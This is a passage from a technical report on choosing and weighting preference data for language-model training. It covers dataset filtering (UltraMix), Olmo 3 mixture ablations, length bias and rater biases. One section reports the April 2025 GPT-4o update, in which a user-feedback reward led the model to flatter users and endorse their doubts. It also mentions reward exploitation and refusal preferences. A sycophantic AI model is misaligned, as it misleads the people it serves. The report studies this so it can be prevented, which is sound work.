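The comparison shows which dataset is most useful as published, but not which has the best pairs. Training on HelpSteer2 involved about 80 updates, compared with more than 2,000 for the Tülu 3 mixture, so HelpSteer2 had little chance to change the models. The ORPO mix improved Llama about half as much as the Tülu 3 mixture did, with a sixth of the pairs. A test with equal numbers of pairs might therefore have ranked the datasets differently.

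MATH, TruthfulQA, HumanEval and IFEval, four of the 14 tests, account for about 70% of the Llama model's gain from the Tülu 3 mixture. The mixture raised the IFEval score from 72.5 to 80.4, while none of the other datasets raised it above 74. This larger gain is consistent with the mixture's contents, since more than a third of its pairs are meant to teach models to follow exact instructions.

Narrow data such as Code-Preference-Pairs can improve a model on some tests and worsen it on others. After training on this dataset, the Llama model scored 13 points higher on HumanEval but 10 points lower on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, and its average over all 14 tests hardly changed. The pattern was weaker in the other models, but all eight improved on HumanEval and lost 1.2 to 6.5 points on WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

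### Settings that favour one dataset

Comparing datasets under the same settings can be unfair, because the settings may suit one dataset better than another. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested this with five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on Dolci Instruct DPO and UltraFeedback, using the same nine combinations of β and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

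They then checked how the best combination for Dolci ranked on UltraFeedback. They measured this as regret, which is 0 if the combination is also the best of the nine on UltraFeedback and 1 if it is the worst. Regret was 0 for the smallest model, 0.25 at 1.7 billion parameters, 0.67 at 4 billion, and 1 at both 8 and 14 billion.

The choice of settings can matter more than whether a model gets preference training at all. In a wider search on Dolci with the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst DPO settings produced models about 295 Elo points apart. The best settings improved on the SFT model by only 176 points, and the worst produced a model that scored below it.

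Dataset size may explain part of the mismatch. The larger models did best on UltraFeedback at the highest learning rate tested, perhaps because larger steps made up for having fewer updates (about 480, compared with about 2,000 for Dolci). If so, the small datasets in Djuhera's comparison had a similar disadvantage.

For Llama and Qwen, Djuhera and colleagues used the settings that the Tülu 3 developers had chosen for their own data, which could have favoured the Tülu 3 mixture. It is somewhat reassuring that the mixture also came first for the six models whose settings came from other projects, although most of those settings were similar. Mahadik and colleagues compared only one pair of datasets and trained once with each combination, so it is unclear how often the best settings differ this much.

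### How UltraMix was built

Djuhera and colleagues used their labels to build UltraMix in five steps:

1. They kept pairs whose prompt the judge model rated "good" or "excellent" and harder than "very easy", and whose chosen answer the reward model scored above the rejected one.
2. Within each dataset, they dropped the quarter of these pairs whose chosen answers had the lowest rewards. For Code-Preference-Pairs, they kept only the top fifth, so that code would not dominate.
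3. When a prompt appeared more than once, they kept the version whose chosen answer had the highest reward. This left about 170,000 pairs.
4. They added 17,000 pairs, which the main text describes as mathematics and code.
5. They added 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with high rewards but only "average" prompts.

The table shows the Llama model's results at each stage, with the Qwen model's average in the last row.

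| Test | Tülu 3 mixture | 170,000 pairs | 187,000 pairs | 190,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 67.2 | 65.6 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| IFEval | 80.4 | 79.4 | 80.2 | 81.1 |
| MATH | 22.7 | 21.2 | 22.0 | 23.6 |
| GSM8K | 79.5 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 82.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.8 | 61.5 | 63.9 | 63.3 |
| Llama average (14 tests) | 54.0 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Qwen average (14 tests) | 59.6 | 60.5 | 61.6 | 62.1 |

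The strict filter improved truthfulness but slightly lowered the Llama model's scores in code, mathematics and following exact instructions. The final version, UltraMix, beat the Tülu 3 mixture by two points with 30% fewer pairs. It also came close to Code-Preference-Pairs on HumanEval and raised the ARC-Challenge score from 55.0 to 58.7. All eight models scored higher with UltraMix than with the Tülu 3 mixture, by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

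### What explains UltraMix's gain

Averaged over the eight models, the 170,000-pair version was 0.2 points better than the Tülu 3 mixture. The next stage added 1.0 point and the last stage 0.4, so the last 3,000 pairs are not the main reason for the gain.

Even that 0.4 may not come from the 3,000 new pairs. The published breakdown by source implies that the last stage added nearly 12,000 pairs from the Tülu 3 mixture and removed almost 9,000 from UltraFeedback, so it changed several times as many pairs as described.

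The contents of the earlier 17,000-pair addition are also unclear. An appendix describes them as high-reward pairs from all five datasets, not only mathematics and code. Its category shares imply a net increase of about 7,000 pairs for mathematics and code and nearly 10,000 for information seeking and reasoning. The improvement at this stage is therefore weak evidence that adding mathematics and code in particular helps.

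Djuhera and colleagues also trained models on versions of UltraMix with some of the filters left out.

| Training data | Llama average | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 mixture | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| Tülu 3 mixture, without pairs whose label the reward model disputes | 54.9 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix recipe, disputed labels removed but no other filter | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| UltraMix recipe, prompt-quality filter only | 53.3 | 58.2 |
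| UltraMix recipe, without the reward filter | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| UltraMix, full recipe | 56.0 | 62.1 |

They conclude that no single filter is enough and that the recipe works because it combines several. But in the second row, removing disputed labels from the Tülu 3 mixture alone gave almost half of UltraMix's advantage for Llama and more than a third for Qwen. The same filter did much worse within the UltraMix recipe, where it also applied to the other datasets. The versions probably also differed in size and share of code, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of each filter.

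About 81% of UltraMix comes from the Tülu 3 mixture, so it is mostly a cleaned version of that dataset with some additions. The published comparisons do not include a model trained on a random 190,000 pairs from the Tülu 3 mixture. If that model also beat one trained on the full mixture, part of UltraMix's gain would come from training on fewer pairs.

Training on UltraMix saves a modest amount of computation. The Llama model took 8 GPU-hours, compared with 11 on the Tülu 3 mixture. Labelling more than 400,000 prompts with a 70-billion-parameter judge probably takes more than the three GPU-hours saved, so the labelling is worthwhile mainly for the better scores or if many developers reuse the labels.

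### Testing one subject at a time

Olmo 3 chose its proportions by experiment rather than by labelling each pair. It started with 100,000 pairs drawn almost uniformly from its prompt pool, except for the cap on WildChat. It then removed one subject at a time. In a second set of tests, it combined 50,000 pairs from this baseline with 50,000 from a single subject.

The table shows results for a development model. "Other sources" are miscellaneous prompts and prompts the team had not used in SFT, including those from UltraFeedback.

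| Preference data | Average of nine tests | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.1 | 70.0 | 13.8 | 56.2 | 29.8 |
| Baseline | 54.3 | 68.5 | 17.0 | 67.3 | 45.4 |
| Without code | 53.6 | 65.9 | 17.7 | 67.9 | 40.6 |
| Without mathematics | 54.4 | 67.0 | 20.4 | 67.2 | 42.9 |
| Without science | 52.8 | 60.0 | 19.8 | 67.0 | 39.6 |
| Without chat | 53.1 | 59.3 | 21.2 | 67.6 | 39.3 |
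| Without exact instructions | 50.3 | 48.3 | 18.7 | 66.3 | 34.8 |
| Without safety | 51.0 | 51.0 | 18.1 | 67.3 | 35.4 |
| Without other sources | 48.3 | 38.6 | 14.9 | 65.3 | 31.2 |
| Half extra code | 51.1 | 51.7 | 18.0 | 65.9 | 36.3 |
| Half extra mathematics | 53.3 | 66.7 | 17.5 | 66.4 | 42.6 |
| Half extra chat | 53.0 | 68.3 | 15.6 | 65.7 | 44.7 |

Adding extra code prompts lowered the HumanEval score by almost 17 points. Removing code prompts lowered it by less than three points, while removing the other sources lowered it by 30. The MATH score stayed between 65 and 68 with every mixture, including the one without mathematics prompts and the one in which half the prompts were extra mathematics.

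The low HumanEval scores probably do not reflect a loss of programming skill. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a harder coding test, rose slightly with extra code. No mixture raised HumanEval above the SFT model's 70.0, so the low scores reflect damage during preference training and not just a lack of coding data. HumanEval and AlpacaEval scores tended to fall together, which suggests a common cause, perhaps a change in how the model wrote or formatted its answers.

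In the four mixtures with the lowest averages, HumanEval accounts for 55% to 60% of the fall in average score from the baseline, so the apparent general benefit of safety prompts comes mostly from this one test.

The team then made nine mixtures by hand, guided by these results and its own judgement, and tested them to choose the final proportions. The handmade mixtures did better than the near-uniform baseline, but picking the best of several candidates tends to exaggerate its advantage. If nine equally good mixtures had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best would score about 0.7 points above their true average. Training on the chosen mixture a second time, or using tests that played no part in the selection, would give a fairer estimate.

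### Why a subject's share is a poor guide

Increasing one subject's share reduces all the others. When the Olmo 3 team filled half the mixture with extra code, it also halved the number of pairs from the baseline. The removal tests suggest that the HumanEval score depended more on the pairs from other subjects than on the code pairs, so having fewer of them could explain why the score fell. To test the effect of more code alone, a developer would have to add code pairs and leave the rest unchanged, although that also makes the dataset larger.

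The share of prompts on each subject also doesn't show what a model will learn from the answers, which can change its scores on tests of unrelated subjects. Training the Llama model on Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only code, raised its TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 56.2, almost as much as training on the Tülu 3 mixture did.

A subject's influence also changes during training, because pairs lose weight as the model learns to order them correctly. Suppose that 90% of a fixed mixture is easy chat pairs and 10% is harder mathematics pairs. At the start, mathematics has 10% of the total weight. If the model later gives the chosen answer a 90% chance of winning in each chat pair but only 60% in each mathematics pair, the weights of a chat pair and a mathematics pair are in the ratio 0.1 to 0.4. Mathematics then has (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 31% of the total weight.

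### How many pairs to use

More preference data does not always give a better model. In Olmo 3, scores on AlpacaEval and on the ZebraLogic logic puzzles rose until the dataset reached about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, then levelled off or fell. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics exam, were still rising at that point. The best dataset size for a chat model could therefore be too small for a mathematics model.

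These tests used pairs from one large and one small Qwen model, and early tests with judged pairs showed similar trends. The team tuned the number of pairs along with the learning rate and settled on about 260,000 pairs for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, 150,000 for the Think model of the same size and 200,000 for the 32-billion-parameter Think model.

In a single pass over the data, training on more pairs also means making more updates. A fall in scores beyond 100,000 pairs could therefore come from training for too long rather than from bad additional pairs. A developer could test this by comparing 100,000 pairs with 200,000 at the same number of updates, going through the smaller set twice. The comparison would be imperfect because the model might memorize the repeated pairs.

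### Automatic selection

Many automatic methods score each pair with a judge or reward model, and the score is the same whichever model will train on the pair. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that a pair's value also depends on the model being trained, the training settings and the objective. Results with public datasets give some support to both views. UltraMix used scores that did not depend on the model being trained, and the mixture helped all eight models. However, Code-Preference-Pairs lowered Llama's science score but not Qwen's.

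RIP, a method from 2025, filters pairs by reward and favours those with a wide reward gap between the two answers. Djuhera and colleagues tried a similar filter on part of HelpSteer3, keeping only the 40% of pairs with the widest gaps. Scores fell by up to about a point for both Llama and Qwen. When they kept every pair whose chosen answer had the higher reward, scores rose by less than a point.

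This seems to conflict with Olmo 3's success with wider gaps, but the Olmo 3 team widened the gap by writing worse rejected answers, while the RIP-style filter discarded more than half of the data and may also have changed the mix of subjects. The result is a reason not to discard correctly labelled pairs just because the gap is small, but it isn't evidence against wide gaps.

AIR, also from 2025, selects prompts while a dataset is still being built. Several models answer each prompt, a judge scores the answers, and AIR uses the variation in scores to measure the prompt's quality. It then favours pairs of good answers with a moderate gap between their scores. A developer with a finished dataset would have to generate and score new answers to use AIR. DOTA avoids some of this work by choosing its questions first.

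*AutoMixAlign* (2025) works on the balance between whole datasets instead of selecting individual pairs. It starts from one preference dataset for each task, such as coding or safety. In ordinary mixing, the developer sets a weight αᵢ for each dataset and trains on the combined loss

α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + … + αₖLₖ,

where Lᵢ is the DPO loss on dataset i. Doubling a weight has much the same effect as drawing twice as many pairs from that dataset. Finding good weights usually takes many training runs, and *AutoMixAlign* adapts the mixture to balance the tasks instead.

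The loss on preference pairs may be a poor guide for this kind of balancing. Mahadik and colleagues found that the loss on held-out pairs had a rank correlation of 0.10 to 0.18 with their combined test scores. Choosing the settings with the lowest loss gave results that were, on average, roughly halfway between the best and worst choices (a regret of about 0.5). They compared training settings rather than mixtures, but a developer should still check that a model trained on a mixture with a lower loss also gives better answers.

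Despite its name, *Data-DPO* (2026) selects examples for SFT, not preference pairs. It measures how single training steps affect the target model and uses the results to rank examples. A reward model learns from these rankings which examples suit the target model, and the final selection also depends on general quality and diversity. The method therefore takes the target model into account, as *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* recommends. However, an answer that is good to imitate does not necessarily make a good preference pair, because the pair's value also depends on the rejected answer.

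Any of these methods for preference data should have to beat a random sample of the same size. The method that Oh and colleagues tested in online DPO did not do so consistently.

Short training runs can reduce the compute needed for such comparisons. Mahadik and colleagues compared the ranking of settings after about 30% of training with the final ranking. On Dolci, the rank correlation was between 0.63 and 0.90, depending on model size. Trying nine settings for 30% of a run each, then completing a fresh run with the best, would take as much compute as 3.7 full runs per dataset. Comparing five datasets this way would take about 18 runs instead of five, but each dataset would have settings chosen for it.

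## General quality ratings against particular skills

A general quality rating is a single score or vote for a whole answer. A preference pair needs only one winner, so developers usually reduce everything they know about two answers to such a rating. An answer can then win because of its tone or layout even if it shows less of the skill the prompt calls for.

### How several scores become one

Cui and colleagues averaged GPT-4's scores for the four aspects of each UltraFeedback answer. To build DPO pairs from HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used only the helpfulness score, one of the five attributes that people had rated from 0 to 4. They dropped the ties, which left 7,221 pairs. To rank newly generated answers, they had a reward model predict the attributes and combined three of them:

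score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

They chose these weights because they best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench.

Public arenas such as LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) record only votes, without the separate scores. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, point out that two options usually differ in many ways, so a single choice does not show which difference mattered.

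Suppose a new landlord asks which forms to file. Answer A names the right forms in a few curt lines. Answer B gives a friendly, well-organised plan but gets one of the forms wrong.

| Answer | Correctness | Helpfulness | Coherence | Average | HelpSteer2 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 | 5.85 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.33 | 6.00 |

B has the higher average score, although it is less correct. It also scores higher under the HelpSteer2 formula, which gives correctness the largest weight. A would score higher only if that weight rose from 0.8 to more than 0.875. Once B is labeled "chosen", DPO treats the pair exactly as if B were better in every respect.

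Such conflicts seem to be uncommon in HelpSteer2, where helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94. But the correctness ratings reflect only the errors that annotators noticed. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier et al., 2024) cites studies in which people sometimes preferred assertive or grammatical answers to truthful ones.

Scoring each aspect separately may help even if the developer then averages the scores. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the averages and another on a single overall score from GPT-4, adding the same human-labelled data to both. The two models' accuracy differed by no more than a percentage point on three sets of human preferences. On a fourth, which neither had seen in training, the model trained on averages reached 65.2% and the other 62.0%. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because GPT-4 saw all four answers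 together when scoring aspects but only one at a time when giving overall scores.

### What raters favour

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for the features that predict which answer people choose. For each pair, they subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This gave 32 features per dataset, with about four active in a typical pair. They then used regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, holding the difference in length constant.

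The table shows some of the results. Annotators in PRISM and Community Alignment started conversations about values. The Reddit data use votes on comments.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual descriptions or roleplay | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
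| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

LMArena's voters and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers have opposite preferences about refusals. They also disagree about flippant jokes, which help an answer on LMArena and Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF. A developer who mixes these datasets may therefore be training on contradictory labels.

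The features are correlations, and some are misleading. Movva and colleagues found that answers in Community Alignment tended to bring up sustainability where it was irrelevant. The annotators do not seem hostile to environmentalism, since 75% describe themselves as in the political centre or on the left, but a reward model could still learn to mark the subject down where it matters. Similarly, a model trained on HH-RLHF could learn to avoid expressing uncertainty even when it should.

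A single rating also hides disagreement between people. Community Alignment's annotators strongly prefer lists to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them prefer paragraphs.

To test a fix, they swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of the LMArena pairs that most strongly showed the dislike of refusals. In many of these pairs, voters had preferred an unsafe answer to a justified refusal. A small reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on RewardBench 2's safety section, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Training with 1,000 labels swapped raised the score to 46.2%, and results on other skills stayed within the margin of error. However, the safety section does not measure over-refusal.

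LMArena uses the same votes to rank models on its public leaderboard. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the rankings with the swapped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

These results cover only subjective conversations. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, so the table does not show how often voters choose a wrong solution.

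### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is one of the few public accounts of how a leading laboratory combines ratings.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

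A small change in reward weights can change which of two answers scores higher. Suppose the total reward is the primary score plus w times the user-feedback score, and a flattering answer gets one point less than a frank one on the primary score and two points more on user feedback. The frank answer has the higher total as long as w is below 0.5, so raising w from 0.4 to 0.6 puts the flattering answer ahead.

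OpenAI released the new model after its offline evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so it probably shared the bias of the new training signal. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user results, and its release checks included no specific test for sycophancy.

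OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had released several changes together, so it is uncertain how much user feedback contributed to the sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Olmo 3 picked up sycophancy from a different source, the models that wrote its training answers.

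### Length bias

Length affects nearly every general rating. *Olmo 3* labelled some pairs with a judge model and others by model size. Both methods favoured length, because judge models tend to prefer longer answers and larger models tend to write them. *Olmo 3* reports that before filtering, the chosen answer was more than 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the judged pairs, and more than 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs labelled by model size.

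Length bias also inflates test results. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) measured this with Tülu 2, an older family of open models. DPO lengthened the 7-billion-parameter model's answers from about 204 to 283 words and raised its AlpacaEval win rate by 4.7 points. The gain was 3.2 points when its answers were compared with reference answers of similar length. Most of the improvement remained, and the larger models lost a smaller share of theirs.

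*SP^2DPO* (2026) explains the length-controlled score in AlpacaEval 2. A logistic regression estimates how much of each win comes from quality and how much from the difference in length. The test then recalculates the win rate with the length difference set to zero. Geng and colleagues think this correction explains a low AlpacaEval score in one of their experiments, where a model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer than one trained with the size rule.

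Developers can also correct the reward model for length bias, most simply by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each token. Another method, ODIN, gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that both methods assume a linear relationship between length and reward. With a penalty of 0.002 per token, an extra 200 tokens lower the reward by 0.4 points, whether they contain a necessary warning or repeat the introduction.

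The Olmo 3 team instead corrected the data by limiting the length difference in chat and multi-turn pairs to 100 tokens. This made the model's answers much shorter after DPO but lowered some scores, especially on mathematics tests such as MATH and AIME, where longer answers help. The model with shorter answers almost always did better in the team's informal trials, so the team accepted the lower scores.

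After RLVR, the model with length control performed better. Its training was also steadier, while runs that started from the higher-scoring model without length control tended to become unstable or get worse earlier. The team suspects this was partly because RLVR limited answer length, to 8,000 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model, and a concise model can fit more useful reasoning into that limit. Choosing the DPO model by its test scores alone would therefore have meant starting RLVR from the worse model.

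### Chat scores against mathematics

The effect of each training stage on chat and mathematics differs between models. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores and MATH scores for the two Olmo Instruct models.

| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B, AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
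| Olmo 3 7B, MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |

DPO raised the chat and mathematics scores of both models. RLVR then improved mathematics further but lowered chat, reducing the larger model's 27.5-point gain by 9.9 points and the smaller model's 21.5-point gain by 2.4. In the largest Tülu 3 model, by contrast, preference training improved chat but lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points.

Researchers often call the loss of other skills during preference training the alignment tax. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measures it as

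F = C(π₀) − C(π),

where C is a model's average score on a set of capability tests, π₀ is the model before preference training and π the model afterwards. With MATH as the only test, F is 3.5 points for the largest Tülu 3 model and −12.2 for Olmo 3.1 32B, so in Olmo's case the tax was a large gain. The result depends on which tests go into the average.

Worse reasoning is an avoidable result of preference training, although *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) describes it as a common pitfall. For Olmo 3.1 32B, DPO raised 18 of the 20 reported scores, including those for code, science and general knowledge. Safety fell by 3.2 points and IFEval by 0.4. The 7-billion-parameter model also improved on 18 of 20 scores.

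The source of the mathematics gain is less clear, since mixtures without mathematics prompts raised MATH scores about as much. The models may have learned a habit from the pairs that helps in many subjects, such as writing out more of the working.

RLVR raised 16 of the larger model's 20 scores. The four that fell were AlpacaEval and three tests of knowledge. The largest drop among those three was 3.5 points on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known facts. Olmo 3's RLVR included general chat scored by a judge model, so a lack of chat training doesn't explain the lower AlpacaEval score. The judge may have rewarded different qualities from those AlpacaEval measures.

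Different tests of general quality can also give conflicting results. Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer2 to train the same 70-billion-parameter SFT model in three ways: DPO on the pairs, PPO with a reward model trained on the scores, and SteerLM 2.0, which trains a model to write answers with requested attribute scores.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
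| SFT only | 7.96 | 32.9 | 39.6 | 60.3 |
| DPO | 8.04 | 30.7 | 41.8 | 63.2 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 33.2 | 39.9 | 56.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0 | 8.28 | 29.9 | 39.1 | 59.1 |

The first three tests all use a judge model to rate answers, but a different method came first on each. Many of the differences on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard are within the margin of error, but the tests also contain different kinds of request. AlpacaEval has mostly simple questions, such as how to wrap a present. More than half of Arena Hard is coding problems that require specialist knowledge, and MT-Bench has requests with several requirements and follow-up questions.

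The changes on TruthfulQA are larger. Wang and colleagues attribute DPO's gain to the close link between helpfulness and correctness in the pairs. They suspect PPO lowered the score because few of its training prompts were multiple-choice questions, the format of the test.

### Keeping skills apart in training

One remedy is to keep the separate scores and combine them only when necessary. HelpSteer2's reward model predicts all five attributes, so a developer can change how much each one counts without collecting new labels. Because verbosity is one of the five, the model is less likely to score a response highly just for being long. With SteerLM, the developer can also request a level for each attribute. Wang and colleagues requested the maximum of 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but only 2 for complexity and verbosity.

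Separate scores cost more to collect, and some are unreliable. Even after HelpSteer2's quality checks, agreement between annotators (weighted kappa) was 0.79 for correctness but only 0.43 for both coherence and complexity.

Some researchers therefore try to recover separate scores from ordinary votes. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) splits a reward model into 20 smaller experts and describes what each one handles. One covers requests for advice on personal, professional or academic problems. But the experts mostly divide the data by topic, so they don't separate correctness from tone within a topic.

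Wojtowicz and colleagues have a language model propose named dimensions of preference, which people can check and edit. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, each with about 450 people, this improved predictions of participants' later choices. Answers from language models seem harder to describe this way. The dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between such answers, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines.

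Rubrics are written criteria for what a judge should and should not count. They can strongly influence a judge, which may follow a bad rubric as readily as a good one. Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels on a set of human preferences and had a language model derive written principles from 65 of the reversed pairs. On new pairs, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the reversed labels when given these principles, compared with 27% without them.

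A rubric can also set a minimum score for an attribute. If answers needed at least 3 for correctness, the landlord's answer B would fail, however friendly it was. Changing the weights is less reliable, because a high enough score for style can still make up for an error. A would win on a weighted average only if correctness counted more than one and a half times as much as each of the other attributes. However, a minimum depends on the judge noticing the error.

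Mixed training keeps the general quality ratings unchanged and adds tasks that reward other skills. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning on exact instructions alone raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores. When the training mixture also included mathematics, code and chat scored by a judge, the model did about as well on IFEval and kept its high AlpacaEval score. Models trained on a single subject earned higher training rewards in that subject than the mixed model, but they did no better on tests. This suggests that the mixture made it harder for the model to exploit weaknesses in any one reward.

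Preference pairs from different sources can complement each other in a similar way. When the Olmo 3 team combined judged pairs with pairs labelled by model size, the model did better on AlpacaEval than with either source alone. It also scored 80.0 on MATH, compared with 72.6 for the judged pairs alone and 79.1 for the pairs labelled by model size. Narrower data can instead weaken other skills, as when training on code pairs lowered a Llama model's science score.

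The newer method of training specialist models and merging them avoids some of these conflicts, because each specialist can have its own data and rewards. Lambert lists the latest GPT models among those trained this way. But a specialist in open-ended chat still needs a measure of answer quality, which for most requests is an overall rating from a person or a judge model.
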